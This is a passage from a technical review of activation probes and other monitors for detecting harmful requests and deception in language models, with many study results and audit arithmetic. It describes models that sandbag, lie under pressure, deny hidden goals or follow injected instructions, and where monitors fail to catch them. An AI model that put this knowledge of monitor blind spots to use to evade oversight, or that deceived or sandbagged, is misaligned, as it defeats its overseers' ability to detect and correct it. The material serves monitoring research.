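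*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a more promising latent. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area leads it to behave badly in many others. Of the latents tested, latent 10 was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. It fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the jailbreaks that activate it most try to change the character the model is playing. This makes it a reasonable candidate for detecting harmful personas, but it might not activate on a harmful request that involves no such character.

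### Harmful requests, refusals and harmful answers

A direction can also detect something that usually accompanies the target concept. Chat models generally refuse harmful requests, so a monitor built on a refusal direction might look like a good detector of harmfulness. It would fail on successful jailbreaks, where the request is harmful but the model complies.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted therefore resembled other harmful requests at the first position and harmless requests at the second.

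To check that the directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless instructions and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether each could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" is the correct answer and also resembles the start of a refusal.

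Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal in a model's activations, but the activations still indicated that the request was harmful. A monitor that reads this harmfulness signal could catch these cases. On persuasion-based jailbreaks, such a monitor for Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation between harmfulness and refusal, and fine-tunes models to link the two directions more closely.

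Harmfulness may itself need several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem to report the opposite. They trained probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, and in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' combined squared length.

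However, this result doesn't establish that one direction covers all kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and used the same small set of harmless instructions for all 55 probes. Any general difference between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as writing style, would affect every probe and make their directions more alike. The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on similar prompts but only 0.65 on new datasets, where guessing would give 0.50. New probes also remained accurate after the researchers removed the first direction for each category.

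Even a perfect detector of harmful requests may not predict which answers will be unsafe. Suppose a tenth of requests are harmful and the model answers half of those unsafely. A detector that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, but does no better than chance at predicting which harmful requests will get unsafe answers, still has an AUC of about 0.97 for unsafe answers. Comparing safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests only would test whether the detector predicts more than the harmfulness of the request.

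*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on open models. Its probe for Llama used only the prompt to predict a judge model's ratings of the response, with an AUC of 0.983. The probe also distinguished safe from unsafe responses to harmful requests, so it did more than recognise the requests.

### Probes matched to types of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether deception needs several monitors. The researchers trained linear probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each training example paired a short factual statement with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The same statements appeared with both instructions, and each probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received.

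The probe used the average activation over the response, excluding the last five tokens. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal", the remaining text ends before it is clear whether the statement is true, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changes the model's state.

The baseline probe used instructions telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. Other probes used instructions for 16 specific types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment, invented sources and dishonesty under pressure, or 34 more general variations of the honest–dishonest contrast. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer, the factual statements and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%.

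Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets in which Gemma wrote its own responses. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The others included games, instructed lies and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. The table shows the mean and five of the individual results.

| Dataset | Baseline AUC | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
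| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK: disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe averaged 0.721, so most of the improvement came from using different probes for different datasets. The gain was almost zero for convincing a user. The largest gain was 0.323, for lies about known facts, where the best probe came from the instructions on dishonesty under pressure.

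An AUC of 0.374 means the baseline usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.626, only 0.071 below the matched probe's, but someone using the monitor would have to know when to reverse them.

One of the errors suggests why this happens. Gemma, instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, answered truthfully when asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The baseline flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies did not. The baseline may have been detecting a departure from the assigned role, which here required a lie. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so it was too broad as well as too narrow.

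The mean of 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own results. Some gain would appear even if all the probes were equally good. With about 200 examples, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the best of 16 unrelated probes would score about 0.07 too high on average. Many of the real probes were closely correlated, which would reduce this effect, but the smallest dataset had only 54 examples, which would increase it.

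The comparison with the best single probe is also uneven, because Natarajan and colleagues chose that probe using 150 held-out examples from three of the datasets but chose the matched probes on the evaluation data. Picking the single probe with the highest mean on all ten evaluation sets would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap between 0.721 and 0.797.

To check whether the choices were stable, they divided each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half, and tested it on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. For lies about known facts, nine of ten random divisions led to the same choice, so the largest gain is unlikely to be just luck.

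A monitor's designer has to choose a probe before seeing the results, though. To test such a choice, Natarajan and colleagues created new datasets for the 16 types of deception. The matched probe ranked among the top three for eight types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and it beat the baseline for 12. The datasets used instructions to produce the deception, which makes it easier for the probes to detect than lies that arise for other reasons.

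The 16 deception probes formed four groups, so they don't correspond to 16 concepts in the model. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. One group contained only the probe for invented sources.

Probes trained directly on each of the ten evaluation datasets reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Some of this success may depend on peculiarities of the datasets, but it shows that layer 20 did contain a signal that a linear probe could use to separate the responses, even when the baseline did worse than guessing. Anyone with enough labelled examples to choose a matched probe reliably should therefore consider training a probe on those examples instead.

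### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most deception probes are trained on models told to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested how well such probes transfer to lies the model tells without being instructed to. In both settings, Llama 3.1 70B received a fact and then a question about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit information. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and a judge model labelled the answers.

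Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best AUC for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two settings was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected for random directions, so the directions share a substantial component but are clearly different.

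The difference was much greater for classifiers that labelled the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, a classifier detected only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. It correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers, so it was classifying most answers as honest. The deception signal may have been weaker without an instruction, leaving many examples on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. If so, both the boundary and the direction contributed to the missed deception.

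Luikham suggests two reasons why spontaneous examples make better training data. Their signs of deception may be subtler, which would force a probe to learn something more general. Their labels also came from a judge and were noisier, while the labels in the instructed data always matched the wording of the prompt, so a probe trained on that data could succeed by detecting the instruction. This second reason could hold even if the model represents both kinds of deception the same way.

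### Shared and specific directions

A probe's failure on a new kind of deception doesn't show that the model represents the two kinds separately. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them.

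Ying and colleagues also found directions specific to one kind of truth. They first removed the shared directions by repeatedly training a probe on all the data and deleting its direction from the activations. They then trained separate probes on each kind of truth. These probes remained accurate on their own kind but were close to chance on the others. The model thus has both shared and specific directions, and a probe trained on a single dataset can learn a mixture of the two.

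A simple calculation shows how this mixture causes misses. Suppose deception of kind i moves an activation by g + 3s_i, and honesty moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Here g is shared by all kinds and s_i belongs to one kind. These directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the noise has a standard deviation of one in every direction. A difference-in-means probe trained equally on n kinds then points along

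$$g + \frac{3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

and its AUC is

$$\text{trained kinds: } \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2\left(1+\tfrac{9}{n}\right)}\right) \qquad \text{new kind: } \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+9/n}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Kinds in the training data | AUC on those kinds | AUC on a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
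| 28 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The model's representation is the same in every row. A probe trained on one kind relies mostly on the direction specific to that kind, which is useless for detecting the others. When trained on more kinds, the probe relies less on the specific directions and more on what the kinds share. Narrow training data is therefore harmful only because the hidden sub-concepts have their own directions, and broad enough training makes those directions matter much less.

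In the row for two kinds, the jointly trained probe is nearly perfect on both, but only because it includes a specific direction for each, and it still does poorly on a third. Success on every kind in the training data is therefore not evidence that a monitor will catch new ones. Ying and colleagues likewise warn that new forms of deception may evade broadly trained detectors.

Their comparison of probes gives a practical way to study overlap. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, they calculate

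$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which gives too much weight to directions along which activations hardly vary. It requires a probe for the new kind, though, so it can explain a miss but can't predict how a monitor will do on a kind nobody has examples of.

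Some apparent misses also depend on what counts as deception. In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because those statements violated the user's expectation. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as one would expect if it had learned literal truth with the labels reversed. Whoever builds the monitor has to decide whether such statements are deceptive, because collecting more data won't settle the question.

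Post-training can increase the separation. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A monitor can therefore detect a narrower range of cases after the model is trained further, even if the monitor's original examples remain valid.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

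In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that broad training can overcome these differences. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, covering games, pressure to lie, misreported tool results and many other settings. Their probes detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes are false. In the training data, the context nearly always showed that the statement was false.

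The probes also detected lies that couldn't be identified from the text alone. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, every type of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that had been given a hidden goal through other training and taught to deny it. For five of them, the probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.997. The AUCs were 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

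The weakest result came from a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Further tests suggested that it might not have believed it had this goal when asked, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Another model had a hidden goal only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. The probes detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly but flagged only 2% of those to other users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model believed its denials when talking to other users.

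The simplest probe in the study averaged linear probes from several layers, so it used only one direction per layer. In tests of agents secretly pursuing a second task, its AUC was within 0.05 of the more complex probes' on most of the larger models. That is harder to explain if each kind of falsehood needs its own direction. On Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, its AUC was only 0.89, against 0.98 for the two best designs.

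Three features of the study limit what it shows about deception in general. The first is that it targets knowing falsehoods. Misleading but true statements don't count, so the study largely excludes evasion, concealment and partial truths, which have their own probes in the work of Natarajan and colleagues.

Hollinsworth and colleagues often added a question at test time, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This also makes different cases more alike, because many kinds of deception become false answers to the same question. On hidden goals, the model's own preference between the two answers had a median AUC of 0.913, about the same as the 0.908 for their most complex probe. Some of the generalisation may therefore come from the question.

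The study doesn't isolate the effect of variety in the training data. Detection of the agents' secret tasks kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, but even the smallest set drew equally on all 28 families. An experiment that held the number of examples fixed and changed the number of families would show how much variety contributes.

### Sub-concepts or narrow training data

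Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, come closest to separating the two causes. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.706 on a report about insider trading, 0.874 on a direct question about the same trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes restricted to the 100 main axes of variation in the role-playing data, but trained on the target datasets, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The role-playing activations therefore varied along axes that could be used to detect the other kinds of deception, but the original probe had weighted them badly.

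Yoo and Skapars then searched for a small set of these axes on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer well. With 8 to 15 axes, the AUC rose to 0.929 for the insider-trading report and 0.832 for sandbagging, closing 97% and 86% of the gap to the probes trained on the target data. They chose the axes using labelled target examples, so these figures are again upper bounds.

A language model, given no target examples, read the texts at the two ends of each axis and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe on the 19 axes it rated highest reached 0.881 for the insider-trading report but only 0.662 for sandbagging. So the role-playing data contained much of what was needed for the report, but sandbagging remained hard to detect from that data alone.

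Narrow training data explains most of the misses by supervised deception probes, in the sense that choosing better examples or axes recovers much of the lost performance without a separate monitor for each kind of deception. Sub-concepts are still part of the cause, since a narrowly trained probe is misled by the specific directions that Ying and colleagues found. Sandbagging and sycophantic lies are the best candidates for separate monitors. To test a candidate, a researcher can train one probe on many other kinds of deception and another on those kinds plus the candidate, with the same total number of examples. If the first probe already detects the candidate well, the earlier training data was too narrow. If only the second does, the candidate depends on information that the other kinds don't supply.

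This remedy doesn't work for a single SAE latent, because its direction is fixed after training. Testing latent 122774 on more French sentences would show which ones it misses but wouldn't make it fire on them. A monitor that detects mentions of living rooms in both languages needs a second latent or a probe trained on both.

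## Auditing a monitor by subtype and deciding whether to split it

A second detector, like the one the living-room monitor needs for French, also produces its own false alarms. Before deciding whether to add one, a developer needs to know how often the current monitor catches each kind of target at the threshold in use.

### Listing the subtypes

The list starts from a threat model, a written account of who might cause harm, how, and what the monitor should stop. Natarajan and colleagues recommend settling the threat model before choosing a deception probe. For some threats, public catalogues supply much of the list. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI language model, and based many of their scenarios on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attack techniques. They treated writing security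 patches as always harmless and stealing credentials as always harmful. Scanning a network can be either, depending on the purpose, so an audit needs harmful and harmless examples of it.

Clustering the examples that activate the direction can add subtypes that nobody thought of, provided the clusters replicate on held-out documents. It can't replace the threat model, because those examples leave out every case that the direction misses.

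Subtypes can also differ in wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness without changing their intent. In eight tries per request, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once and 340 of the indirect versions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 21% of those it answered. The probe's AUROC of 0.91 on the indirect requests does not show this gap. A miss matters much more when the model answers, so the audit should report the catch rate on answered requests separately.

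Harmless inputs need a list of subtypes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers separated ordinary traffic from harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened.

Testing every combination of properties soon requires too many cases. Five kinds of misuse, three languages and two prompt lengths make 30 combinations, or 3,000 cases at 100 per combination. It is more practical to vary one property at a time and add only the combinations singled out in the threat model.

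### Collecting cases and fixing the threshold

The test cases should not have been used to train the monitor or choose its threshold. Written or simulated cases are often the only way to get enough examples of a rare subtype, but they may be too easy. Alfano and colleagues found that data from real deployments was harder than their synthetic conversations at the same thresholds. Results for the two sources should therefore be kept separate.

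The audit then has to use the deployed monitor's threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe that read an agent's activations just after the agent received a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow it. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to allow a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another on the test data.

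False alarms should be counted per conversation or task if that is what an alarm interrupts. If a monitor makes n independent checks in a harmless conversation, each with a false-positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a p = 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n = 10 independent checks is 40%. Checks in the same conversation are rarely independent, but as Gao notes, the chance always lies between p and np. The simplest solution is to record the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold using those maximum scores.

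A low false-positive rate takes many harmless conversations to establish. Suppose the developer places the threshold at the highest score among m of them. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores happen to fall outside the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability below δ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that means 59 conversations for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. The conversations must be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the deployment. The calculation doesn't estimate how many harmful cases the monitor will catch.

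### Recall and false alarms for each subtype

Consider a deception monitor with three subtypes to catch: fabricated facts, omitted facts and sandbagging. The figures in the table are invented.

| Subtype | Share of cases | Recall | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 80% | 95% | 28% |
| Omission | 15% | 60% | 41% |
| Sandbagging | 5% | 10% | 31% |

Overall recall is the average weighted by share:

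$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.855$$

The monitor has an overall recall of 85.5% but misses nine in ten cases of sandbagging. Overall recall is a poor way to detect this failure, because it would be 85% if the monitor caught no sandbagging and 90% if it caught every case.

Overall recall also depends on the mix of cases. If sandbagging grew to half of all deception and the other two subtypes kept the same ratio to each other, overall recall would fall to about 50%, even though the monitor and its recall on each subtype stayed the same. This matters especially for misuse, because people who want to avoid a monitor can switch to whatever it misses.

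One of the Gemini probes, an attention probe, had an overall error of 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% of a small language model doing the same job, but it missed 87.9% of attacks in very long prompts. The overall score weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting is reasonable for a product with many harmless users, but it made this failure easy to overlook.

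Alfano and colleagues reported a similar contrast when they replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. Their probe reduced the share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged.

How many cases does each subtype need? To estimate a recall of r to within a margin of e with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

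$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{e^2}$$

For a recall of 10% and a margin of 6 percentage points, n is about 96. A random sample would need about 1,920 deceptive cases to include 96 sandbagging cases, so collecting sandbagging cases deliberately and using the known shares to calculate overall recall is better. If the developer can't estimate the recall in advance, assuming 50% gives the largest requirement, 267 cases.

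The approximation is good enough for planning but works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is better for the report itself. If the monitor catches a share r of n cases, and z = 1.96, the interval is

$$\frac{r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Catching 10 of 100 sandbagging cases gives an interval of 5.5% to 17.4% for the detection rate. Catching 2 of 20 gives 2.8% to 30.1%, which is too wide to show whether a new version of the monitor is better.

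The Wilson formula also works when the count is zero. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested as monitors, flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so the interval for its false-positive rate is 0 to 0.12%.

When a developer tests many subtypes, the worst result will look bad partly by chance. The developer should test that subtype again on new cases before building anything for it.

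False alarms need the same breakdown. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short prompts from ordinary traffic, but 6.7% of short harmless questions about security and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it. Security professionals would therefore get far more false alarms than other users. A developer can limit the false-alarm rate for each group instead of for all traffic combined, but checking a 1% limit requires at least 299 harmless cases from every group.

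### The price of a split

Suppose the developer replaces the deception monitor with three detectors, one per subtype, and flags a conversation when any of them does. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, together they flag

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 2.97\%$$

of harmless traffic. To keep the total at 1%, each can have only

$$1 - 0.99^{1/3} \approx 0.33\%$$

A stricter false-positive limit means a higher threshold, which lowers recall. For example, suppose a detector's scores on harmless traffic follow a bell curve, and its scores on fabrications follow the same curve shifted upwards. If it catches 95% of fabrications at a 1% false-positive rate, it catches 90% at 0.33%.

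If the new detectors for omission and sandbagging each catch 80% of their own subtype within their share of the budget, overall recall is 87.7%. That is only two points higher than before, because recall on fabrication, which makes up 80% of the cases, falls by five points. But recall on sandbagging rises from 10% to 80%. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of miss does, which overall recall doesn't measure.

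The developer doesn't have to divide the false-positive budget equally, and doesn't need to assume independence if they measure the combined rate. If three detectors always raised false alarms on the same conversations, each could use the full 1%. Alfano and colleagues had separate thresholds for harmful requests and harmful assistance by the model. They first set both at the same false-positive rate, then shifted them together until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

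Setting a separate threshold for a 0.33% false-positive rate with 95% confidence takes about 895 harmless conversations, three times as many as for a 1% rate. Extra detectors may also add little. Karne found that when two existing monitors shared a 1% false-positive limit, combining them almost never caught more than the best single monitor.

### Comparing the designs

The bell-curve model also gives rough figures for two options that take less work than splitting the monitor. One is to lower the existing monitor's threshold, and the other is to lower it and have a second reader, either a language model or a person, decide whether each alarm is justified. The table assumes that this reader confirms 95% of the flagged real cases of every subtype and 10% of false alarms.

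| Design | Fabrication | Omission | Sandbagging | Harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 95% | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| One direction, lower threshold | over 99% | 90% | 41% | 10% |
| Three detectors | 90% | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Lower threshold and second reader | 95% | 86% | 39% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold raises recall by about 30 points for both omission and sandbagging. Recall for omission reaches 90%, but the monitor still misses most sandbagging, even with ten times as many false alarms. Karne found the same pattern in a harmfulness direction in Gemma. With the threshold loosened to allow 10% false positives, the direction still missed half of the indirect requests that the model answered, compared with 14% of those the model refused.

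A second reader makes the lower threshold affordable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this design:

 a cheap classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only those it flags. Because a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal, the cheap classifier can flag more traffic without blocking many harmless users. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) was about as robust as its predecessor and reduced the extra computing by a factor of 5.4.

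Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. They kept the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% or so of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Neither arrangement helps with cases that score too low to reach the second reader, so sandbagging stays at 39% in the table.

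Retraining one probe on examples of all the subtypes avoids dividing the budget, and the deception-probe results suggest that it often works. Karne's experiments with Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, show that the harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. Training on all three wordings of each harmful request raised recall from 24% to 98% on the requests Gemma answered, but also increased false alarms. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels of bluntness reduced false alarms and left recall at 89%. Harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous were a poor substitute, because the classifier learned from them to discount indirect wording.

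A non-linear probe can cover several subtypes without a separate threshold for each. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested, MultiMax, computes

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j\, \langle v_k, y_j\rangle$$

where y_j is a transformed version of the activation at token j and the v_k are H learned directions. Each direction can respond to a different subtype, but the developer calibrates only the total. Taking the maximum also keeps a short attack from disappearing in a long prompt. With a plain average, 100 harmful tokens among 900,000 would make up about one part in 9,000 of the score.

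Auditors should therefore look for the cause of a miss before adding a detector. The attention probe that missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts was already non-linear. Training it on long prompts reduced the figure to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Another version averaged over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3.0% after training on short prompts alone. The problem was how the probe combined tokens, so a separate "long-prompt attack" direction would have been the wrong remedy.

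Non-linear probes need more data, however. The probe for Beam, which carries a running memory from token to token, has about 350,000 parameters, and Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages. It did better than a simpler probe without memory only when trained on more than 10,000 passages. If a subtype has only 100 known examples, they are unlikely to be enough to train such a probe on their own.

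No design was best on every kind of input. When both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent conversations, and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On single cybersecurity requests, Kimi K3 and the other two language models separated harmful from harmless better at low false-positive rates. The best Gemini probe also varied by test set.

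### Translating activations into text

All these monitors look for something the developer has already specified. Tools that translate activations into text could reveal subtypes missing from the list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a tool, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

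In one test, automated auditors had to discover the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. When the auditors could not see the training data responsible, they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

A natural language autoencoder's explanation can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. The explanations sometimes mention phrases that never appeared in the text. Those errors are easy to check, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

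Compute is another obstacle, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to explain. At 300 tokens each, explaining a single layer's activations across a 19,000-token conversation would take 5.7 million tokens.

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic used its activation-to-text tool in pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

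In a subtype audit, such tools are best used on a few cases that the monitor missed. If the explanations for several missed cases share a theme, the developer can collect new examples of it and measure the monitor's recall on them. That measurement is then the evidence for the proposed subtype, even if some of the explanations were wrong.

### When one direction is enough

One direction is enough when every subtype calls for the same response and the monitor catches each at the required rate. The developer should set the required rates before seeing the results. The rates can differ between subtypes because some misses do more harm than others. To show that recall on a subtype is at least 90%, the developer needs a confidence interval whose lower end is at least 90%. With 100 cases, the monitor must catch at least 96.

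In the deception example, suppose all three subtypes lead to the same human review and the required recall is 80%. Only fabrication meets that requirement. A lower threshold with a second reader would raise recall on omission to 86%, but sandbagging needs new training data or another detector. Retraining one probe on all three subtypes is the better first step because it keeps a single threshold. If that probe still misses too much sandbagging, or catches more of it only by missing more fabrications, a separate sandbagging detector is justified.

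One monitor can flag two behaviors that call for different responses, as long as a second reader can reliably tell them apart afterwards. For example, a developer might want to withhold a fabricated answer but repeat a test on which the model sandbagged. Separate monitors are necessary only when the response has to begin before anyone can read the flagged case, or when one monitor can't catch both behaviors often enough.
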